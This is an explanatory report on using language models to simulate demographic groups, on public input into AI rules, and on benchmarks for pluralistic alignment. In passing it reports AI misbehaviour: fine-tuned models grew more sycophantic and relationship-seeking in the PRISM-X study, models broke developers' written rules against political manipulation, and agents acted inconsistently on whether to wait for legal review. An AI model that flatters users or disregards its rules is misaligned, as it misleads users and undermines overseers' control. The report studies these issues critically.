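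The study tested four open models with three kinds of prompt, simulating 300 people per country. It used two surveys: six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and a personality test in three. The last column of the table shows the square root of the scores, as an estimate of the size of the differences.

| Prompt | Preservation | Differences compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184% to 501% | About 1.4 to 2.2 times as large |
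| Short persona, expanded into a profile | 44% to 99% | About 0.7 to 1 times |
| Detailed persona | 14% to 59% | About 0.4 to 0.8 times |

The detailed personas came closest to each country's real answers, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but they flattened the differences between countries most in all eight. Ordinary scores don't detect this because those differences are small compared with the models' other errors. On the World Values Survey questions, giving every country the same average answers would produce only 9% of the models' typical error. The models may not be the only cause of the flattening, since the researchers drew the personas' attributes from the same list for every country.

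Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers for different groups more alike. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. All six then matched individual respondents better, but their answers varied much less across countries. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterward, while real people scored 37.9. The human score compares individuals, so part of the loss is disagreement within countries. For one Nigerian persona, training made the match worse in every model family.

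Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, studied written answers instead of survey options. They recruited 3,200 people, some of whom wrote as themselves while others imitated a group they did not belong to. They also prompted four models from 2023 to answer as members of 16 identity groups, collecting 100 responses per group for each question. They then tested whether the models' answers were closer to those of people writing as themselves or to the imitations.

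When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models often sounded like outsiders. Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each group, using six measures and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that online text rarely states its author's identity, so text that names a group is often by outsiders. They found no such effect when the models judged whether a message was toxic.

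The models also gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. But when Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to divide 1,000 hypothetical people among the options, the answers within groups were more spread out than real ones. The two results are consistent if models give too narrow a range of answers when responding as one person, but too wide a range when describing a group.

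### People who belong to several groups

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also tested whether models combine traits when simulating groups such as Black Republicans. They used 15 Pew surveys and eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A model makes characteristic errors when simulating Black people and different ones when simulating Republicans. If it uses both traits, its errors for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of the two. If it ignores race, for example, they should resemble its errors for Republicans in general.

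A single trait explained the errors better in 75% to 82% of cases. In simulations based on GPT-4o-mini, noise meant that even a model that combined traits perfectly would get 40% on this test, while one that always ignored a trait would get 84%. The newest models did no better than the older ones, and telling models to consider both traits did not help. Models ignored race and religion more often than the real data justified, although they shaped opinion most. The identities that GPT-4o-mini ignored were mainly those of minorities, such as Black, Hispanic, Asian and Jewish respondents.

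Real opinions combined more simply. For people with traits A and B, this estimate worked well:

share among A + share among B − share among everyone

If a car-free center has the support of 50% of all residents, 60% of older residents and 35% of shop owners, the estimate for older shop owners is 60 + 35 − 50 = 45%. With real survey shares for each trait, this rule's estimates for pairs of traits had an average total variation distance of 0.062 from the real answers, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini's personas. A city that knows how each group answered separately can therefore probably estimate the views of people in both groups more accurately with this rule than with a persona prompt.

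This also supports partial pooling, which often assumes that traits add up in a similar way. But the evidence comes from American multiple-choice surveys. Homan and colleagues found that race and gender had strong joint effects on safety ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. The effects of traits may add up less simply for opinions about harm than for opinions about policy.

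### Minorities within minorities, and people surveys miss

An accurate average for a small group can still leave out members who disagree with it. When Wang and colleagues' models answered as non-binary people, they often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as if everyone's experience were the same. One real participant instead described using both "he" and "they". *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a similar problem in summaries of 1,000 opinions. Every model was worse at representing people who thought their own opinion was a minority one. A summary of shop owners' views could likewise leave out an older shop owner who supports the car-free center.

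Surveys also miss some people entirely. After Hurricane Milton, an online survey in Florida reached too few Hispanic residents. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) asked a model to predict which groups such a survey would miss. The model correctly ranked Hispanic residents near the top, but it put Black residents first, although their share of the sample was within one percentage point of their share of the population. Its full ranking had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real gaps.

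Survey weights can make a few respondents count for more, but they can't supply views that nobody in the sample expressed. Synthetic respondents have the same limit. The personas in Kim's study included nobody under 19, so 19-year-olds represented everyone aged 10 to 19, and their answers were off by about 12 points.

### Remedies

Changes to the prompt or settings have helped only a little. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", which usually brought answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote. Using names helped less for White men and women, and many identities have no typical names. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's.

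Simulated answers are more useful as one input to partial pooling. For groups with no respondents in the sample, Kim's model had an average error of 11.1 points when it used answers from 50 people in other groups. Adding simulated answers from Google's Gemini as a predictor reduced this to 8.3, and answers from another model, EXAONE, reduced it to 10.3. The pooling model uses data from the other groups to estimate how much weight to give the simulated answers. Kim added this test after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating on new data.

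The most dependable remedy is oversampling, which means deliberately recruiting more members of a small group and then giving each one less weight in the overall total. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a city, and 10% of residents hold a view. These are the margins for two ways of surveying 1,000 people:

| Sample | Margin for the group | Margin for the city |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from the group, 950 others | 8.3 points | 1.9 points |
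| 400 from the group, 600 others | 2.9 points | 2.3 points |

By oversampling the group, the city loses very little overall accuracy and learns far more about the group. But it has to find members who are willing to answer.

Members of a group can also check what a model writes about them. The reviewers should belong to the group, because Wang and colleagues found that outsiders imitating members write differently from the members themselves. Wu and Bodhwani recommend recording where members disagree and including questions that different groups answer similarly. A model that invents differences between groups on those questions is exaggerating.

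But a handful of reviewers is not enough. If one member in ten would object to a description, there is a 35% chance that a random group of ten reviewers would include no one who objects, and a 4% chance with thirty. The city's survey reached only five older women in the minority religion. Asking thirty women from this group to read the chatbot's answer would cost much less than surveying thousands more residents. Their reviews would probably reveal a common objection that the answer leaves out, though they would not measure precisely how many women hold each view.

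## Setting limits when values conflict

Reviewers from a small group can find what an answer leaves out, but other residents may object to what the reviewers want added. The city then has to decide before training which disagreements its chatbot should reflect, because no loss function can make that choice. Training a model to match the share of residents who hold each view treats a 60/40 split the same way whether the disagreement is over a car-free center, whether vaccines cause autism, or whether landlords may turn away Muslims.

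### Four kinds of dispute

| Dispute | Example | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Did last year's trial closure reduce traffic injuries? | Give the evidence, even if most residents believe otherwise |
| Taste | Should the new square have a fountain or a lawn? | Follow the user's preference |
| Moral judgment | Is it fair to restrict driving so that others breathe cleaner air? | Set out the main positions |
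| Safety | Should the chatbot help an angry driver find the home address of the councilor behind the plan? | Refuse, even if most users would want it to help |

Real questions often mix these categories. A proposed closure raises the factual question of whether it would hurt shops and the moral question of whether the loss would be worth it. People also disagree about which category applies. One resident may see a joke about cyclists as a matter of taste, while another sees it as abuse. Whoever sorts the questions has a lot of power, because calling something a safety matter usually ends the discussion.

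### Four positions on limits

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes how researchers disagree about what language models should be aligned with. Some would combine people's preferences, others would derive principles from a fair process or follow the norms of each context, and others would represent people's disagreements. A developer who has to set limits can choose among four broad positions.

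A developer could follow the local majority. A model used in Brazil would then apply Brazilian norms about religion or humor rather than norms chosen in a foreign head office. But a majority may want the model to demean a minority, whose members can't easily leave. Defenders of majority rule can reply that democracies make laws by majority vote, and that the developers who would otherwise decide are a far smaller group. This argument works for defaults on which someone has to lose, such as how formal the answers should be. It is weaker when the losing side suffers serious harm, which is why democracies also limit what majorities may do.

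A floor of rights gives such limits priority over local opinion, which decides the rest. The model would refuse everywhere to help someone stalk a neighbor or deny a family a home because of its religion. Critics ask who decides what the floor includes, since a company can easily present its own country's contested values as universal. The best reply is that every model has some kind of floor, and that a short written list of serious harms needs less agreement than a full set of values and is easier to challenge. But the list can't settle some conflicts, such as a dispute about abortion in which one side appeals to a right to life and the other to a woman's right to control her body.

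Another option is to let users choose within bounds. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, works roughly this way. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's platform rules come first, then the instructions of the product's developer, then the user's. A user can ask for a different tone, but can't lift the platform's ban on the targeted manipulation of political views. The main weakness is that choice protects at most the person who makes it. An abusive message harms whoever receives it, and a user who asks for constant agreement may never see a good counterargument. Supporters can answer that the bounds are meant to prevent harm to others, and that within them two neighbors can have different chatbots without either having to accept the other's choice. Someone still has to set the default for people who choose nothing, and OpenAI's *Collective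 alignment* (2025) acknowledges that defaults are powerful.

Finally, the model could show the disagreement and take no side. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* says this is common among institutions that don't want to look biased, but not good enough when the stakes are high. On a factual question, it treats an error as equal to the evidence. The commenter would have the model distinguish sharply between facts and values. It could then state firmly how the trial closure affected injuries and treat only the question of fairness as open. That answers most of the objection, but some moral questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, are not open either, and few people want a balanced overview of them.

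Each of these positions suits a different kind of dispute, so they conflict less than they seem to. A floor suits questions of safety, user choice suits questions of taste, and an overview suits most moral questions. Majority opinion is useful for defaults that everyone has to share. The hardest cases are those where people disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

### Who finds an answer toxic

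Ali and colleagues measured such disagreements and then trained models on them. Between September 2024 and January 2025, they recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone who believes in patriarchy.

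People who rated the same response gave different ratings 85% of the time. They also judged 21% of the responses they found emotionally aware to be toxic, though a developer might expect those two judgments to exclude each other.

The 18% gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings is a difference in odds. The last column of the table converts the odds into shares, assuming that half of the comparison group agrees that a response has the quality being rated.

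| Quality | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men | Women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black participants | White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
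| Sensitivity | Black participants | White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | 0.59 | 37% |

These seven are the only significant results among 70 coefficients, and chance would produce three or four. Five of them have p-values of 0.002 or less, so they are probably real. The two results for conservatives are less certain. Country made no significant difference to any of the five qualities, which weakens the case for following local majorities. A German model and an American one would have received much the same feedback, and the differences within each country would have remained. The result might not hold for countries less alike than Germany and the United States.

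### What the feedback did to the models

Ali and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions without safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained with DPO on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'.

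These results don't show that some groups give better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of emotional awareness to every model, and nobody asked Black participants which model seemed more emotionally aware to them. Raters within each group were also far from unanimous. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Technical choices had larger effects. The table shows how much each kind of training reduced toxicity compared with the original models.

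| Choice | Version | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | 0.242 |
| | Three points | 0.225 |
| | Two points, without neutral ratings | 0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | 0.158 |
| | One rating at random | 0.146 |
| | Only unanimous responses | 0.039 |
| Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together | DPO | 0.159 |
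| | Group relative policy optimization | 0.020 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information. The results for averaging make this less certain. Averaging also hides disagreement, since an average of 3 can come from three people who all chose 3 or from people who chose 1, 3 and 5, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done badly because many of its results were random. Responses had only 3.1 raters on average, and the researchers broke ties at random. Two raters who disagree always tie, as do three who all choose different ratings. This would explain why majority voting scored so similarly to picking one rating at random. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many judgments to learn from.

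The five-point scale's 22% advantage over the two-point scale has a similar complication, because participants only used the five-point scale. The researchers converted their answers afterward, discarding the neutral ones for the two-point version. People given only two options might have answered differently.

DPO's effect was about eight times as large as that of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for toxicity and three times as large for emotional awareness (0.084 against 0.029). These results come from one dataset and one setup, and GRPO worked well in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Training with DPO on toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243 and also raised emotional awareness by 0.068. Adding the emotional awareness ratings made the reduction in toxicity about a third smaller and did not significantly improve emotional awareness.

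Ali and colleagues argue that inclusive training improves safety instead of competing with it. Their results on disagreement are consistent with that, but their comparison between men and women is not. A developer who wanted only the lowest toxicity score would leave out the men's ratings, but representing the public would require keeping them and probably accepting a slightly worse score. The experiment measures the difference in scores but can't determine which goal a developer should choose.

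### Do models know that groups differ?

Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, introduce Demo-SafetyBench, a set of 43,050 prompts in 14 areas such as self-harm, hate speech and financial crime. Each prompt comes with a demographic profile. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, rated how unsafe each prompt was in light of its profile, from 0 to 1. The main measure, demographic sensitivity, is the variance of the groups' average scores:

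sensitivity = average of (group's mean score − overall mean score)²

GPT-4o had the lowest sensitivity and Llama 2 the highest, and Naseem and colleagues count a low figure as good. But the benchmark doesn't compare the models' scores with human ratings, so it can't answer the question in its title. A model that ignored the profile would get a perfect 0, even if the groups disagreed. The models may also have the gender difference backward, since all three rated prompts as slightly riskier when the profile was male, while the men in Ali and colleagues' study found responses less toxic than the women did. The two studies used different texts, so this is only a hint.

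The sensitivity figures also look wrong. The reported value for GPT-4o is 0.119 in one place and 0.092 in another. Its published averages differ most by age, from 0.36 for people aged 18 to 25 to 0.46 for those over 40, but that gap implies a variance of only about 0.0025. A better benchmark would measure the distance between each group's real ratings and the model's predictions for that group, as survey benchmarks do.

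### Asking the public to write the rules

Some developers have asked the public where the limits should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a project called Collective Constitutional AI. A constitution is a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticize and compare its own answers. The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. They voted on proposed principles through Polis and could add their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

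Polis identified two groups with different opinions. To settle conflicts, the organizers favored statements that both groups supported, scoring each one by multiplying its support in the two groups. For example, a statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although it has fewer supporters overall if the groups are equal in size. The organizers left out statements that divided the groups, such as those on whether to prioritize individual liberty or collective welfare. They also removed duplicates and irrelevant or hateful statements.

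About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one test model on each constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased across nine social categories and performed about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic took only one principle from the project, on respecting disability rights, into the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

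Because this way of settling conflicts keeps only what both groups accept, the public's constitution offers the least guidance on the questions that divide people most. An earlier process funded by OpenAI concentrated on those questions. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes how 500 Americans considered topics such as what a chatbot should do when someone asks for advice about abortion. The designers of the process compiled the values that participants considered wisest into a "moral graph".

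### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, its rules for its models, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August 2025, it published results from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could compare the public's preferences with its rules.

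People agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the rules capture people's preferences, because the ranking model had already been trained on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its rankings might have matched people's nearly as often without the Model Spec, and testing it without the document would have shown how much the document contributed.

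A reasoning model suggested changes to address the disagreements and tested whether they improved agreement. Separately, a researcher read people's explanations and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed points that the automated method missed, for example that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided on the proposals by weighing the public's preferences against safety policy and practical constraints. The company focused on preferences that participants shared and did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

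*OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update* reports that, in response to public input, OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular people. There is a reasonable case for overruling the public on tailored political content, because a person who ranks one response at a time can't see the danger of the same persuasion aimed at millions. But overruling the public also means that participants were advisers and that OpenAI kept the final decision on the most contested limits.

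### Recording the conflicts in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI returned to the same participants' judgments with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the criteria they had rated or written for 986 prompts. Participants scored criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible.

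In a follow-up with 982 people and new responses to 140 of the prompts, people preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The two versions ranked responses almost identically, so removing the conflicts made predictions of people's preferences only slightly less accurate.

It is less clear that the core version is neutral. When a parent asked for help explaining "our beliefs on being gay" to a child, one core criterion required the model to avoid expressing personal opinions, and another required it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These are hard to reconcile, and a parent whose religion teaches otherwise would see the second as taking a side. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

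Even the full version loses disagreement once it becomes a score. Each criterion that a response meets contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the average is 0 and the criterion has no effect on the score, as if nobody cared about it. The formula can also give one person as much influence as 16. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that only its author rated, at 10. The published list of criteria is therefore more useful than the score, because readers can see the conflict and decide how to weigh it. Hitzig and colleagues offer the dataset for diagnosing models and do not announce any change to OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback.

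### Rules that models don't follow

A limit the public agrees on has little effect if the model doesn't follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) used models as judges to test how well 16 models followed developers' written rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules and did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Both models are now old.

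Newer evidence suggests that the wording of a request can matter more than the rule. Libert and colleagues gave nine leading models three dilemmas, such as a chemical leak in which an agent has been told to wait for legal review but sees signs that waiting will cause harm. They counted either choice as acceptable and measured only whether the agent was consistent. No model was consistent across all three dilemmas. In the most extreme case, paraphrasing the situation without changing any relevant fact changed how often an agent took an action by 99 percentage points. Even if a city settles its limits through public debate, whether its chatbot respects them could therefore depend on how a question is worded.

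## Testing the fine-tuned model

After fine-tuning, a developer has to find out whether the model represents people better or has only become good at its training objective. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The benchmark came out in September 2025 as MVPBench, and the researchers revised and renamed it in August 2026.

### How MVPBench works

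The benchmark starts from the profiles and ratings in PRISM. GPT-4o labeled each participant's preferences on seven dimensions, such as creativity, factuality and safety. For each question, it also wrote one answer that matches the participant's preferences and one that opposes them. For someone who cares about factuality, the matching answer to a question about an old bridge might stick to documented dates, and the opposing one might add a colorful legend. The first version had 24,020 such items and three metrics:

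- Preference Alignment Accuracy is the share of a model's own answers that LLM judges consider a fit for the user.
- Optimized Preference Alignment, or OPA, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two prepared answers.
- A similarity score measures how close the model comes to the matching answer.

Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the pairs with LoRA and DPO.

| Test | Before | After |
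|---|---|---|
| OPA | 44.08% | 99.60% |
| Similarity to the matching answer | 5.87% | 26.60% |
| Outside preference test | 50.47% | 54.90% |

The first row looks like near-perfect alignment. In the first version, however, OPA counted an item as a success whenever

π(w)/π₀(w) > π(l)/π₀(l)

Here w is the matching answer, l the opposing one, π the model being scored and π₀ a reference model. DPO's loss falls as the left side grows relative to the right, so the score mostly confirms that the training ran properly. A model can pass while favoring the opposing answer. Suppose the reference model gives the matching answer a probability of 1 in a million and the opposing one 4 in a million, and training changes these to 0.9 and 2 in a million. The ratios of new to old probability are 0.9 and 0.5, so the item counts as a success, although the matching answer has become less likely and the opposing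 one is still more than twice as likely as the matching one.

The 44.08% is also hard to interpret. If the untuned model were its own reference, both ratios would always be 1, no item could succeed, and the score would be 0%. So the figure must come from a different reference model or formula, which the first version did not identify.

That version also didn't explain how the items were divided between training and testing. Each participant has about 17 items. If a developer puts a random 80% of all items in the training set, practically every test item will come from someone who also has items in the training set, so the model could score well by memorizing individual participants.

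### What the revision changed

The revised benchmark has 23,763 items from 1,396 people, and nobody's items appear in both the training and test sets. OPA no longer uses a reference model. For each item, the margin is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the matching answer minus that of the opposing answer. The score is the share of items whose margin exceeds a threshold, averaged over the thresholds 0, 0.2, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

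| Model | People not in training | UF-P-4, an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.7% → 83.3% | 18.2% → 20.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.4% → 78.2% | 18.1% → 19.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 27.1% → 86.2% | 19.6% → 21.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 27.1% → 88.8% | 20.1% → 22.2% |

These gains are more credible, but they are still weak evidence that the models learned to serve different people. A score of 26.7% means that the average item passed 1.6 of the six thresholds. To pass the third, a model has to make the matching answer about seven times as probable per token, which an untuned model will rarely do. If no item passed the third threshold, the untuned Llama 2 7B already gave the matching answer a higher probability on at least 80% of items.

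After training, the same model passed five thresholds on average, so the margin was above 6 for at least about half of the items. Log-probabilities can't exceed 0, so a margin above 6 requires the opposing answer to have an average probability below 1 in 400 per token, which is extremely low for fluent English. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making opposing answers implausible, which a model can do without writing better answers itself. The revised paper scores the tuned models only by OPA, so it doesn't show what they write.

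The model may also have learned to pick the matching answer without using the profiles. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every item, and its opposing answers may have a recognizable style. Most people want factual answers, so the matching answer is often simply the better one. Removing the profile or replacing it with another person's would show how much of the score depends on it.

### Countries represented by one person

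Liang and colleagues also compared five commercial and open models across 74 countries and regions, using judges' ratings of the models' answers. In the revised results, scores range from 0% to 5.6% for Honduras, from 5.6% to 27.8% for Brazil and from 0% to 44.4% for Kenya. These are all multiples of one-eighteenth because PRISM had exactly one participant born in each of these countries, and each score is based on eighteen items about that person. This is too little data to show how well a model serves a country's population. When five models fail on nearly all of someone's items, that person's profile or reference answers may also be at fault. The paper now describes its country scores as diagnostic signals, not estimates for national populations.

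The judges seem only moderately reliable. A human reviewer checked 200 cases and agreed with them 87.5% of the time on whether an answer fit the user. But most of the answers fit, so chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, based on the published kappa of 0.53.

The paper establishes that inexpensive training can teach several models to separate the two kinds of answers for people they have not seen, with consistent results over three runs. Little of this carries over to UF-P-4, where the gains were only 2% to 4% as large. UF-P-4 simulates four kinds of user, who disagree because each puts a different quality first: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. Their disagreement is much simpler than that among PRISM's participants.

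### Asking the participants themselves

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the original PRISM participants back. In September 2025, almost two years after the first study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. Another was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices. The third was trained similarly but also learned a short numerical code for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt, and for some people it was a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

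| Model | Favorite opening answer | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's choices, with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning improved ratings, but three-quarters of the improvement came without any personalization. Anyone who compared only the first and third rows would have attributed the whole improvement to learning individual preferences.

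Longer answers also accounted for some of the improvement. The tuned models' opening answers were about 49 characters longer than the original's, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, length alone would multiply the odds by 1.25. The actual factors were 1.46 for the personalized model and 1.31 for the other tuned model. The personalized model kept a significant advantage after the researchers adjusted for length. The prompted model's low scores were largely due to its short answers. The researchers tested prompting only on small open models with unoptimized prompts, so a leading model might do much better.

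Participants also rewarded behavior that may not be good for them. The tuned models scored about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. Both traits raised ratings even after adjusting for length. Because blind ratings measure what people like in a short conversation, developers have to check separately for flattery.

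Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants' overall ranking of the models was nearly the same as the real one. They were much worse at predicting individuals:

| Source of the ranking | Identified the participant's favorite |
|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings of the same conversations | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
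| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Guessing | 25% |

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2%, although the order was random. Simulated raters can help a developer discard a clearly worse model, but they can't confirm that a model suits a particular person. The two tuned models were so close that one version of the simulation reversed their ranking.

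### What to hold out

Everyone in the PRISM follow-up had contributed training data, so the study can't show whether new people would like the tuned models. It did include a new topic, emotional well-being, and fine-tuning still had an advantage on it. A held-out test shows only whether a model generalizes to the kind of thing held out, which could be questions, people, groups or years.

Surveys often ask nearly the same thing twice, so a random split can put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) removed near-duplicates from its Pew questions before splitting them. That left 50 test questions on religion, so each question changes the score by two points. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 14 points.

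A large number of test answers doesn't make up for a small number of questions. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tests on 10,000 pairs of respondents and questions, but it divides only 21 questions between training and testing, so its result is much less certain for new questions than for new respondents.

All of a person's answers should go into the same set, either training or test. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) splits simulated users this way. Where the data has no user IDs, it groups similar persona descriptions and assigns each group to one set. It also keeps a separate validation set for choosing the best version of the model. If a developer instead chooses among twenty versions by their test scores, the best score will be partly due to luck.

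If a developer leaves some older residents out of the training data, testing the model on them shows whether it works for other older residents like those in the data. To claim that the model works for groups missing from its training data, the developer has to leave out all older residents, and repeat the test with several other groups, since one success could be a coincidence.

Zhu and colleagues trained models on detailed demographic profiles and built separate tests for new profiles (6,240 items), new countries (7,973) and new kinds of value questions (7,340). On the new questions, models of all four sizes predicted individuals' answers more accurately after training. But the two larger models did slightly worse on distributional pluralism, meaning that the distribution of their answers moved further from that of people's answers.

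A model trained on one year's survey may not track changes in opinion. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this that uses decades of answers to the General Social Survey. A model should beat a forecast of no change. If support for a car-free center rises from 40% to 48% between surveys, repeating the old figure gives an error of 8 points, so a model that predicts 45% has learned something about the trend, unlike one that predicts 38%.

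The later survey must also be newer than the base model's training data, or that data may include the survey's results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its 961 questions from older surveys. As a further check, it set aside two later poll reports until its method was final, and its main findings held up on both.

### What to compare it with

The most important comparison is between the fine-tuned model and a well-prompted model that has the same information about the group. The developer should make this comparison with the untuned version of her own model, to see what training added, and with the strongest model she could use instead, to see whether training was worth it.

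Testing on only one group can also overstate the effect of fine-tuning, because the model may already give that group's answers by default. On the political questions in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, the model gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time before fine-tuning. Tuning it for liberals and testing it only on them could produce a high score even if the tuning had little effect.

The test should include some questions on which groups agree, to catch a model that has learned to exaggerate differences. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* includes a question chosen for its high consensus in its test set, along with contested and culturally sensitive ones.

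General ability should be tested separately. Zhu and colleagues report that their models kept their general ability on five standard benchmarks, but such benchmarks can miss a loss. Nelson Jo's model trained on short game-show answers improved on a knowledge test but could no longer finish a story. Someone should therefore also read samples of what a fine-tuned model writes.

### Adding personas to behavioral tests

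A model that has learned to follow group profiles may also follow them when it shouldn't. *Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this by repeating an existing benchmark with personas from different backgrounds and adding a new benchmark designed to be pluralistic. Current models responded quite differently to different backgrounds, and some drifted almost 12% from the baseline.

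Whether such a drift is bad depends on the question. If a model refuses 95% of requests for dangerous instructions, but only 83% when the prompt describes the user as a retired chemist, that is a safety failure. A 12-point change in its answers on whether to close the city center could be an improvement if it brings the model closer to what retired chemists think. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance which questions a persona should not affect, such as factual questions and dangerous requests, and on which questions the answer should move toward the group's.

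Several 2026 studies help with the second kind. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) asks the same World Values Survey questions with and without a persona and keeps everything else identical, including the software that reads the answers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) fits its measurements on 181 questions and tests them on 45 new ones. It also compares choosing a version of a model by how strongly personas change its answers with choosing one by how closely its answers match people's. A developer who used the first method could choose the version that stereotypes most.

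### Claims and the results that would refute them

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned more than its training items | New people and new questions, without near-duplicates | It does no better than the untuned model |
| It uses the person's profile | Remove the profile or swap in another person's | The score hardly changes |
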